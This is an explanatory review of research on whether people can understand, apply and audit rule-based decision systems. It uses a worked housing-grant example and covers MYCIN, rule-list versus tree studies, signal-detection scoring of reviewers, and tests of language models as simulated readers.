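# Can people understand and check decision systems made of written rules?

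## What a transparent rule-based system is, and what understanding it means

A transparent rule-based system is a decision system whose complete logic consists of explicit rules that people can read. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this is the result". Public agencies use such rules to decide who qualifies for a benefit, hospitals to warn against a drug, and lenders to turn down a loan. In some systems experts wrote the rules, and in others an algorithm found them by searching past cases for patterns.

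Many researchers assume that this makes the system understandable. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, write that rule-based models "epitomize" interpretable models, though they also list the defects of such models. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that if-then rules closely match forms of logic people already use in their own reasoning. This is partly a claim about people, so experiments can test it. Comprehensibility here means how well a given person can use the written rules to do a given task, such as predicting a decision. The same rules may therefore be comprehensible for one task but not for another.

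### Rule sets, rule lists, trees and tables

Take an invented housing grant. An applicant answers four yes/no questions: whether the household has a low income, whether it rents its home, whether it includes a child, and whether its savings are over a fixed limit. The rules are these:

- R1: if the household has a low income and rents, grant.
- R2: if savings are over the limit, refuse.
- R3: if the household has a low income and a child, grant.
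- Default: refuse.

Suppose a man on a low income rents a flat, has no child and has savings under the limit. He meets both conditions of R1. His savings are too small for R2, and R3 requires a child, so only R1 applies and he gets the grant. Now suppose a couple with a child rent their home and have savings under the limit, but their income is not low. R1 and R3 both require a low income, and R2 requires large savings, so no rule applies and they are refused by default. Working out each decision takes well under a minute.

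The last line is a default rule, which supplies the result when no other rule applies. Without it, the couple would get no answer. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) lists this gap among the known difficulties of unordered rules.

R1 to R3 form a rule set, which is a collection of if-then rules without an order, so that several can apply to the same case. Siala and colleagues give an exact definition. A rule is a pair (L, o), where L is a list of conditions joined by "and", and o is a result. The rule fires on a case when the case meets every condition in L. The default rule has an empty L. The result for a case is then:

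- the default result, if no other rule fires;
- o, if every rule that fires has the result o;
- whatever a separate tie-breaking policy dictates, if the rules that fire have different results.

The housing grant has no tie-breaking policy. Neither of the two applicants above needed one.

A rule list puts the same kind of rules in order, and the first one that applies decides the result, so there are no ties. The order also changes how a person has to read the rules, because the meaning of each one depends on all the earlier ones having failed, as Krishnamoorthy (2026) points out in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*. A decision tree is a branching series of tests in which each case follows one path to a result. Each path amounts to a rule, and exactly one rule fires for each case, so the tree needs neither a default nor a tie-breaking policy. A decision table lists combinations of conditions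 in rows, each ending with its result. A complete table for four yes/no questions has sixteen rows, and each further question doubles the number.

### Having the rules, reading them and foreseeing what they do

People who call a system transparent often don't distinguish between obtaining its rules, understanding each rule, and working out what the rules do together.

People may be unable to see a system's rules even when the rules are simple. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and its maker keeps the formula secret. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), the product's documentation indicates that people could interpret the model if the company published it. A company can also reveal only part of its rules. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*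 (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a method by which a lender can give each refused applicant a true reason while revealing as little as possible of its rules. For example, a lender that refuses everyone with an income below 5,000 could tell a 20-year-old applicant that it refuses people who have an income below 5,000 and are 20 or younger. This statement is true, but the applicant could wrongly conclude that turning 21 would help.

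Reading a single rule is usually easy. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) presented decision logic for loans and fraud detection to finance professionals and AI researchers in four notations, and 92 to 100% of responses correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction. The participants were used to such material, and the question concerned one condition at a time. The reader also has to understand the terms in the rule. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) therefore distinguishes between the interpretability of a model's structure and that of its variables, because a threshold on a variable that an analyst has transformed may mean nothing to the person applying it. For example, any caseworker who knows the savings limit can understand "savings over the limit", but not "component 3 above 0.41".

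Even when people can read each rule, they may not be able to predict what the rules will do together. Krishnamoorthy examined models built by RuleFit, a method in which every rule that fires adds a positive or negative weight to a score. Across five datasets, the average number of rules firing on a single case ranged from 6.7 to 19.2, and the maximum was 35. Two of the rules covered almost exactly the same cases, but one had a weight of −1.23 and the other +0.17. A reader could understand either rule perfectly and still not know what the model concludes about those cases. The housing grant rules don't add up weights, so their readers don't have to do this arithmetic. Krishnamoorthy counted rules and conditions, not human mistakes, and says that studies with domain experts are still needed.

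### How rules got their reputation

The belief that written rules explain themselves owes much to expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules. Researchers at Stanford built one of the best known, MYCIN, to advise doctors on diagnosing and treating infections. Its explanations grew out of a debugging command. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of that work, recounts that Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added the command to display the rule currently in use, in the programming language LISP. At weekly meetings the team realised that showing the same rule in English would give a doctor a partial justification for the question on the screen.

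A doctor could answer a question from MYCIN by typing WHY. In one consultation, the question was whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The first WHY brought up a rule connecting this to a suppressed immune system, and the second a rule connecting a suppressed immune system to treatment with corticosteroids. The third brought up the last rule in the chain, under which corticosteroid treatment is evidence for *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.4, and for two other organisms, if the patient has bacterial meningitis and there is only circumstantial evidence. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected both experts and laypeople to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions this way.

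William Clancey, a member of the team, then tried to use the rules for teaching, on the theory that rules taken from experts would be understandable and useful to medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reports what went wrong. One MYCIN rule is, in effect, not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under 8 years old. The justification is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which people mind for social reasons. This justification is not in the rule or anywhere else in the program. When Clancey's team asked physicians who believed and followed such rules why the rules were correct, the physicians very often could not say. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled having the same trouble when reading a rule. He wrote, "I knew what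 all the words meant", but he did not know why the rule was right.

Some conditions also served purposes that their wording did not reveal. A rule about meningitis in alcoholics required that the patient be older than 17 and be an alcoholic. The age condition was there to stop the program from asking about alcoholism when the patient was a child, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics, but it looks like a medical criterion. The order of conditions within a rule determined the order of the questions, while the order of the rules often reflected only when somebody had typed them in. Reorganising the rules for a successor program took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them.

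MYCIN solved problems well without any of the missing reasons, so leaving them out did no harm in ordinary cases, but it matters in unusual ones. A doctor needs to know that the rule against giving children tetracycline exists because the drug stains teeth to have a basis for breaking it when a child's infection may be fatal. The reasons also matter to anyone who wants to change the rules. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013) uses MYCIN to illustrate a more technical difficulty. When rules deal in certainties, each can reasonably be treated as meaning the same thing whatever the other rules contain. This rarely holds when rules deal in strengths of evidence, like the 0.4 above, because it requires strong assumptions about which pieces of evidence are independent of each other.

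Rules came back into favour as a response to machine learning. Rudin calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. People commonly try to explain a black box by building a second, simpler model that approximates it. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. If it agrees 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are false, and the person relying on them does not know which ones. A model that is interpretable from the start provides its own explanation, which is exactly what the model computes.

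Rudin also disputes that interpretability has to cost accuracy, at least for tabular data with meaningful variables. The main exhibit is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20; otherwise if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; otherwise if there are more than three priors; and in every other case it predicts no arrest. On the Broward data its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. CORELS keeps its lists short by charging for length. It looks for the list that minimises

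(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

so with λ at 0.01 an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts errors by at least one percentage point.

### Rules that are visible and still hard to follow

The penalty for length implies that a rule list can be too long to understand. Zachary Lipton had already made this point in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He calls a model simulatable if a person can take a case and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He calls it decomposable if each part makes sense by itself. Written rules tend to be decomposable if their variables are meaningful, but whether they are simulatable depends on their size. Lipton concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", and that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than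 a compact neural network.

Lipton also noticed that size can mean the size of the whole model or the number of steps needed to decide one case. A full tree with ten yes/no tests on every path contains 1,023 tests. Deciding a single application takes only ten of them, but somebody who wants to know what the tree does in general has to consider them all. Later work keeps Lipton's criterion and adds limits. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) does not count rule systems with too many rules as simulatable, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees so that they count as simulatable.

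A rule set is sometimes long because rules are a poor way to express the underlying idea. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree that has to learn whether one quantity exceeds another. A person can state that in five words, but a tree that can only compare each quantity with fixed thresholds has to approximate the boundary with a staircase of small steps. The result is many if-then rules, each readable on its own, from which the reader is unlikely to recover the simple idea.

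Rudin and Lipton agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Rudin holds that no single definition of interpretability fits every domain, cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, and criticizes algorithms that use 200 conditions where five would do. Neither gives a measured limit on what a particular reader can follow when doing a particular task.

In their legal paper *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) observe that critics of algorithms use "secret", "opaque" and "unintelligible" as if they meant the same. Publishing the rules ends secrecy, but the rules can still be inscrutable if they are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Selbst and Barocas treat the ability to simulate a model as the minimum form of understanding, and allow that it may be partial, as when someone knows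 how two of the inputs affect the result but not the rest. They note that bureaucracies were producing convoluted rules long before machine learning, although learned models can be far more complex.

Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutability from nonintuitiveness, in which a person can see and follow the logic but cannot give a sensible account of why it should be so. Their example, borrowed from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, is a marketer who chooses which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. The rule is simple, but reading it does not show whether it is a good one. Selbst and Barocas conclude that judging such a rule requires knowing how its makers arrived at it, which calls for records of the development process as well as a description of the model. Clancey's tetracycline rule also came without a reason, but in that case a sound one existed and nobody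 had written it down.

### Who has to understand what

How much of this matters depends on who is reading. The author has to make the rules express an intention, for instance that the housing grant should reach poor households without reserves. Officials, physicians and learning algorithms such as CORELS have all produced rules, and *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) uses a language model to write clinical decision rules. A language model may produce rules that no person has had to think through.

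The operator uses the system while it runs and must predict what it will do. In the grant office, this is the caseworker who enters the answers and wants to know the result before submitting them. A case reviewer checks a single applicant's decision after the system has made it, and confirms or overturns it. Both can do much of their work by applying the rules to the facts of the case, as with the two applicants above.

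The rule reviewer checks the rules themselves, often before there are any applicants. The reviewer has no case file to work from and must judge whether the rules give the intended result in every case they allow, including combinations of answers nobody has thought of yet. Of all the tasks, this one depends most on predicting how the rules work together and on knowing the reasons for them, the kind of reasons left out of MYCIN.

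Finally, the affected person is the applicant. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the questions of people who build a system, such as whether it is working as intended, with those of people subject to it, who may want to know whether they are being treated fairly and what they could do differently to get a better outcome next time. A refused applicant can check the rules for a change in circumstances that would alter the result. Judging whether the treatment was fair also requires some view of whether the grant should have those rules at all.

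## How understanding of written rules is tested

A caseworker, a reviewer and a refused applicant use the same rules for different purposes, and researchers have designed different tasks to test understanding for those purposes. A question about the housing grant can serve as an example of each task.

### The tasks

In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output for a given case, and the score is the share of predictions that match the system's output. For example, a person might be asked to predict the housing decision for a woman who has a low income, owns her home, has a child and has savings under the limit. R3 applies, so the correct answer is "grant". Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote rules about which foods or medicines suit particular aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants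 saw the rule set, three facts about an alien and a dictionary of categories, and ticked the items that would satisfy the alien. Some experimenters also test memory. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, left a decision tree on the screen in some trials and removed it in others.

In answer checking, participants are given an output and say only whether it follows from the rules. For example, if they are told that the system refused this woman, the correct answer is no. Lage and colleagues call this task verification. Case reviewers do similar work, and in both settings the proposed answer may influence the judgement. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI recommendation changes how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient.

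In counterfactual simulation, a person says which change to a case would change the output. The couple from the earlier example are tenants with a child and small savings whose income is not low, and the only single change that would get them the grant is a low income. Experimenters test this skill in different ways. Lage and colleagues named a change and asked whether it would affect the alien's satisfaction, another yes/no question. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had participants choose one attribute and move a slider until they thought the output would flip. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, showed people an animal that a tree classified as, for example, a fish, and asked what would make it an amphibian. Participants had to mark whether each attribute must change, must stay the same or was irrelevant.

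In an error detection task, the participant looks for faults in the rules themselves. For example, the housing rules give two different results for a low-income tenant with savings over the limit, because R1 grants the application and R2 refuses it. The experimenter plants faults and counts how many the participant finds, and should also count the sound rules that the participant wrongly reports as faulty.

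In a paraphrase task, readers state the rules in their own words, for example in one sentence on who gets the grant. Someone then has to grade the sentences, and graders can disagree. In the reverse task, readers write a rule from a description. Suppose the council decides that low-income families with a child should get the grant whatever their savings. Adding "and no child" to R2 would work, but adding a new rule that gives these families the grant would not, because R2 would still refuse them. An experimenter can grade this answer mechanically by running the new rules on all sixteen combinations of answers. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, recount studies by Greenman and colleagues in which people translated between English and a formal logic. Participants tended to do well when turning formulas into English, and many of their misconceptions appeared when they wrote formulas.

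Validation is the rule reviewer's task of judging whether rules do what their writers intended in every case, so the participant needs to know the intention as well as the rules. If the grant is meant to reach poor households without reserves, R1 to R3 fail a childless homeowner with a low income and no savings. No rule applies to this person, so the default is refusal. This person is a counterexample, a case where the outcome follows the rules but not the intention behind them. Siu and colleagues set a task of this kind with rules for a team in a game of capture the flag. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey the rules. Piltaver and colleagues use "validate" differently, for checking a statement about animals against a tree, with no intention involved.

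How comprehensible a notation looks can depend on the task used to test it. Siu and colleagues summarise a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer in which students of the specification language Z were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. In Piltaver's survey, 18 students and teaching assistants classified animals correctly 98.1% of the time. They were right 62.5% of the time when asked to find an unusual property of a class, such as mammals that lay eggs, using decision trees built for that question.

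### Predicting decisions without knowing the rule

Forward simulation is popular partly because it is easy to score. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people who predict well can also state the rule. Their experiment had 200 participants and a simulated AI that sorted wavy curves into two classes by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Similar bumps occurred elsewhere by chance, so participants needed a heatmap that marked the relevant stretch. The heatmap covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch, depending on the group. After 20 practice trials with feedback, each person predicted 20 more classifications without it and then described the pattern the AI used.

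The four groups averaged 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Even with a fully correct heatmap, many people stayed near chance while others did very well. In that group of 51, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 right, which would happen by guessing about six times in a thousand. Only 12 of those 23 named the real rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. People who named the real rule usually predicted well, with 12 of the 14 getting at least 16 right.

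Some of the mismatch may arise because an abstract curve is hard to describe in a sentence or two, and the two graders initially disagreed on 27 of the 200 descriptions. The participants also had to work out the rule, whereas readers of a transparent system are given it. With written rules, people could easily be better at stating the rules than at applying them, since someone can quote R1 and R2 perfectly and still not notice that both apply to the same tenant. Either way, a good score on one task is weak evidence of ability on the other. A paraphrase test also has to prevent people from copying the rule's wording.

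### Chance, time and confidence

A percentage score means little without the chance level, which is the score a person would get by guessing. The chance level is 50% for a yes/no question and 33% for a question with three options. For counterfactual simulation, it can vary from case to case. In the couple's case, only one of the four possible changes gets them the grant, so a guesser has a 25% chance of picking it.

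People can also score well by always giving the same answer. The housing rules give a clear result for 13 of the 16 combinations of answers, and 10 of those results are refusals. A participant could score 77% on those 13 by answering "refuse" every time, without reading the rules. To prevent this, Lage and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false answers in their yes/no tasks. In Siu's experiment, half the rule sets were valid, so a participant who approved all of them would have scored about 50%, above the actual average of 45%.

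Response times can reveal difficulty that accuracy does not. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and the rule sets then differed mainly in response time. They counted only correct answers, timed from when the question appeared until the participant submitted an answer. Using the interface also takes time, which can distort comparisons. Piltaver and colleagues estimated that each drop-down menu took 1 to 2.5 seconds to use, and their counterfactual questions required up to six menus.

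Confidence matters because a reviewer who knows when to be unsure can ask for help. People are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers they give with 90% confidence are right. Siu and colleagues measured confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". Such a scale can show whether people are more confident when they are right, but it can't strictly establish calibration. In this study, participants were hardly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

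### Why 60% accuracy can mean passing most faults

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of sound and faulty rule sets, and a reviewer approves 80% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones. The reviewer is right about 80% of the sound rule sets and 40% of the faulty ones, or 60% overall, which is better than chance even though the reviewer approves most of the faulty rule sets. If nine in ten rule sets were sound, the same reviewer would score 76% with no improvement in skill.

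Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people distinguish signals from noise, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. The measure of ability is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of sound rule sets approved) − z(share of faulty rule sets approved)

d′ = z(0.8) − z(0.6) ≈ 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In this model, each rule set gives the reviewer an impression of how sound it is, and these impressions vary but are better on average for sound rule sets. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ as the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer can't tell sound rule sets from faulty ones. At 0.59, the impressions overlap heavily, and a reviewer given one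 sound and one faulty rule set would pick the sound one about two times in three.

A second number, the criterion c, measures the readiness to approve. It is minus half the sum of the two z values, here about −0.55, and a negative value means a leaning towards approval. Three reviewers with the same d′ can behave very differently (figures rounded):

| Reviewer | Sound sets approved | Faulty sets approved | Accuracy if half are faulty | d′ | c |
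|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Neutral | 62% | 38% | 62% | 0.59 | 0 |
| Strict | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0.59 | +0.55 |

The lenient reviewer passes three times as many faults as the strict one, although their overall accuracy is the same. If told to be tougher, the lenient reviewer could perform like the strict one without understanding the rules any better. Leniency is the bigger worry because Siu and colleagues found an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge rules sound whether or not they are.

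A test that counts only the faults found has the opposite weakness, because a person who rejects everything gets a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, therefore recommends including statements that are true but surprising. It also addresses the problem that z is infinite for shares of 0 and 1, which are common when a test contains few faults. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so a reviewer who approved none of four faulty rule sets would get 0.5/5, or 10%, instead of zero.

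A low d′ may occur because the reader of a rule set lacks skill or because the rules lack the information needed, and the score alone does not show which. MYCIN's tetracycline rule, for example, did not include the reason for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring AI systems as a search for cues, which have to be accessible before anyone can notice and interpret them.

### Counting rules and asking readers

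Tests with people are expensive and slow, so researchers often count rules, conditions or levels of nesting instead. These counts are related to difficulty, but not closely enough to replace a test. In Piltaver's survey, the number of leaves in a tree (the end points where it gives a result) correlated at 0.95 with how hard people said the tree was to understand, but only at 0.42 to 0.66, depending on the task, with the time they needed for a correct answer. The depth of the leaf that a question concerned predicted performance better, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.94. The survey had only 18 respondents, so these figures are imprecise, but they fit Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the number of steps needed for one case. Siu and colleagues found that neither nesting depth nor the number of symbols significantly predicted accuracy in validation, although their rule sets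 covered a narrow range of sizes.

Readers' own ratings are even easier to collect, but they can be badly wrong. Among Baer's participants with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the two groups with the worst heatmaps, whose predictions were close to chance, 40% and 37% still agreed. Averaged over the groups, no rating correlated with accuracy above 0.24. On the hardest task in the study by Piltaver and colleagues, some respondents rated the questions easy but got almost all of them wrong. Ratings did track response times in the experiments by Lage and colleagues, who point out that participants may simply have liked quick questions because they earned more per hour when they finished faster.

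### Language models as stand-in readers

Another way to save money is to have a language model take the test instead of people. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. They argue that a model can get the order right even when its scores are wrong. The right order is guaranteed if the model's errors on two explanations differ by less than the human scores do. In one of the five studies, people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% with three kinds of teaching material, so an error of three points on one of them could change the order. In another, on improving a classifier, 12 of the 14 models showed a difference in the same direction as people had, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for only five.

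Kenny and colleagues do not want models to replace user tests. Written rules call for extra caution because a ranking can show that one notation is better than another even if nobody understands either well enough to approve a rule set.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether the models use the explanations at all. *ConSim* (2025) introduced a form of forward simulation in which a language model reads explanations of a text classifier and predicts the classifier's outputs. The 2026 paper repeated and extended this work on six datasets with four language models. Each test used 40 texts, 20 to learn from and 20 to predict, and the classifier had misclassified half of the 40. A simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the true label would therefore be expected to score 0.5.

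The simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task and the names of the classes. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both. Adding explanations changed little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as a concept that counted against that label. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

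Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0", which is meant to force the simulator to use the explanations, lets an explanation help just by revealing those names. They added a dummy explanation that only linked each hidden label to its real name, for example Class_0 to "surgeon". It beat every genuine method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier decides.

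These simulators were small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not use step-by-step reasoning. They also simulated text classifiers, not written rules. But the same shortcut exists for the housing grant, since a model could predict many decisions correctly from general information about benefits, without using R1 to R3. Poché and colleagues recommend unfamiliar tasks and many cases where the system's decision differs from the obvious answer. However, if *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) is right that models cannot imitate people in situations far from their training data, models are least reliable as stand-ins for people on unfamiliar tasks.

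A stronger model might have the opposite problem, reading the rules correctly where people would make mistakes. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions earlier work in which simulated participants were more accurate than people, a "hyper-accuracy distortion". *UnexpectedParrots* itself has a more modest use for models, which is to find the survey questions that different groups might misread, before real participants see them.

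Bin Rawshan and colleagues built human limits into a simulated reader, a program that forgets, makes random errors and trades accuracy for speed. Across 12 experimental conditions, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91. But they had first fitted the program to each participant's answers, so the result shows only that it can reproduce a completed experiment, not that it can replace one.

### What a convincing study needs

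Tests with people are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128 of them (0.7%) reported testing their methods on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search terms included "user test" and "user interview" but not "user study", though even a tenfold undercount would raise it only to 7%. In many of the 128 papers, researchers tested tools meant for doctors or pilots on students, or consulted only two or three experts. In some, they only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable.

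The participants should resemble the people who will use the rules, including those who struggle to follow them. A benefits office, for example, can't exclude applicants who don't understand its rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed 367, mainly because the rest had failed the practice questions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues kept 340 and excluded another 300. Such filters remove people who click through for the payment, but also people who can't follow the rules, so the remaining scores are weak evidence of how the general public would do.

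The rules people see in a test should be the complete system that makes the decisions. Bin Rawshan's decision trees approximated a neural network, which is the kind of explanation Rudin objects to, and they matched the network's output on 90% of the test cases. The experimenters marked people's predictions against the network's output, so someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90%, whereas they would score 100% with a transparent rule-based system.

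A test of whether people can review rules needs both faulty and sound rule sets, with enough of each to estimate d′. It should also give participants expectations like those of real reviewers. Siu's participants did not know how often the rules would be faulty, whereas a reviewer in an office may have approved the last fifty rule sets and expect the next one to be sound too.

Finally, studies should use rules as long as those in real systems. The trees that Piltaver's respondents rated had at most ten leaves, the longest rule sets in Lage and colleagues' experiment on length had ten lines, and Bin Rawshan's trees were at most three tests deep. In Krishnamoorthy's models, far more than ten rules could fire on a single case.

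## Following written rules in a single case

People do best when they apply rules they can see to a single case. In experiments with short rules, most participants get most answers right, and extra length mainly slows them down. They do worse when they have to remember the rules, and often even worse when asked what would change a decision.

### The steps, and how each can go wrong

The reader first has to find a rule that might apply. This takes only a glance with the three housing rules, but a list of thirty has to be searched. A reader who overlooks a rule gets no warning, because the other rules or the default still give an answer.

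Next, the reader tests the rule's conditions against the facts. When "and" joins all the conditions, the reader can discard the rule as soon as one fails. Rules that mix "and" and "or" are easier to misread. One line that Lage and colleagues wrote about their aliens applies when an alien is "calm or nodding and sunny". The usual convention is to group the words joined by "and" first, so a calm alien satisfies this line in any weather. A reader who groups "calm or nodding" together would wrongly require sunshine for a calm alien too.

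Some rules also require an intermediate result. In an example from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), under one line an alien is sad on a rainy weekend, and another lists which foods suit a sad alien. The reader has to work out that the alien is sad, remember this, and find the line that uses it.

Finally, the reader has to follow the order of the rules, if they have one, and apply the default when no rule matches. The housing grant could be written as a rule list that begins with savings: if savings are over the limit, refuse; otherwise, if the household has a low income and rents, grant; otherwise, if it has a low income and a child, grant; otherwise, refuse. A mother with a low income and savings over the limit meets the conditions on the third line. A caseworker who goes straight to that line will expect a grant,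 but the mother should be refused under the first line.

The default takes the most checking because it applies only when no other rule does. In a list of ten rules, a reader has to check all ten before using the default. In a balanced decision tree with sixteen end points, a reader can settle any case with four tests. Formats that contain the same logic can therefore take different amounts of work to follow.

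### Tables, trees and chains of "otherwise"

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues report in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016) that the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers recorded accuracy, time and confidence. The results favoured single-hit decision tables, in which every case matches exactly one entry.

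The reader of such a table does not have to think about order, ties or a default. The disadvantage is size. The housing grant needs sixteen rows as a complete table, but only three rules and a default as a rule set.

Rule lists have performed poorly in several comparisons. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) presents a method for learning rules in which one condition can name several values. Describing married or divorced people in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon takes one such rule, instead of eight conventional rules with one value per condition. Wang tested the format on undergraduates in a machine learning class, 66 of whom passed a screening question about rules. Each student saw five models, each built by a different method from the same credit card data, and used each model to predict two cases.

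The students were most accurate with Wang's format and one other unordered format. They were least accurate with the only method that chained its rules with "else if", and Wang suspects that the ordering was the reason. Length does not explain the result, because these lists averaged 15 conditions and students scored higher with two unordered methods that averaged 23 and 35. However, two predictions per model are weak evidence for ranking the formats.

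*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) found a similar weakness among more expert readers. In the study, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about two models of diabetes risk. One was a decision tree with 31 nodes, counting both tests and end points, and the other was a much shorter rule list. To answer one question about the list, students had to see that only its first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. Sixty-five percent answered correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree.

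In a tree, readers can see which tests apply to a group of patients, because the other tests are on different branches. In a list, they have to work this out from the lines above. Bastani and colleagues point out that to relate the first rule in their list to the sixth, a reader must also reason about the four in between. The same students answered questions about a controller that balances a pole on a cart, for which the study compared a tree with an unordered rule set. This time the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, which fits the idea that order causes much of the difficulty.

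Lage and colleagues mention a third comparison, by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in which participants described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from rule sets than from rule lists. The three studies had consistent results, but each was run by researchers who had developed a method for producing the format that did better. Having to read rules in order probably does little harm in a list as short as the CORELS one for predicting arrests, where the reader has to keep track of at most three rules that did not apply.

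### Depth, length and new definitions

Within one format, the difficulty of a question can depend more on how much material it involves than on the total amount. Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people 98 questions about decision trees with 3 to 11 leaves and two to four branches at each test. They also varied question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to reach to answer the question, from 1 to 7. Question depth was the most important influence on difficulty, ahead of the number of leaves, the number of branches and the depth of the whole tree.

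This finding agrees with the group's earlier survey of 18 people and comes from many more respondents. A large tree can be easy to apply to most applicants if the common cases reach a decision near the top. Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose measuring a tree by a weighted sum of the depths of its leaves.

Rule sets don't have depth in this sense, so researchers have varied other properties. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people and analysed 452. Lage and colleagues, who were largely the same team, followed with the larger study described earlier. The 2018 participants only checked stated answers, while those in 2019 also made predictions and answered counterfactual questions. Both studies had one version about food and another about medicine. The researchers changed four things:

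- the number of lines, from 2 to 10;
- the number of terms in each result, such as "vegetables and candy or spices", which has three;
- the number of new concepts, such as "windy", which one example defined as "checking the news or coughing";
- how often the same condition appeared in different lines.

They also compared two ways of presenting a new concept, either defining it on a separate line and using its name in other lines, or writing out the full definition wherever the concept was needed. The table shows the estimated number of seconds each change added to the time taken to answer correctly, giving the lower and higher of the estimates for food and medicine.

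| Change | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One more term in each result | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| Naming concepts on separate lines | 11.8–15.3 | 7.9–13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 |

In the 2019 study, going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. Repetition had no statistically significant effect. The 2018 figures show less clearly whether new concepts or extra lines slowed readers more. Eight more lines added 26 to 30 seconds and four more concepts added 18 to 34, and Narayanan and colleagues concluded that extra lines had the biggest effect. In both studies, repetition slowed readers less than new lines or new concepts did.

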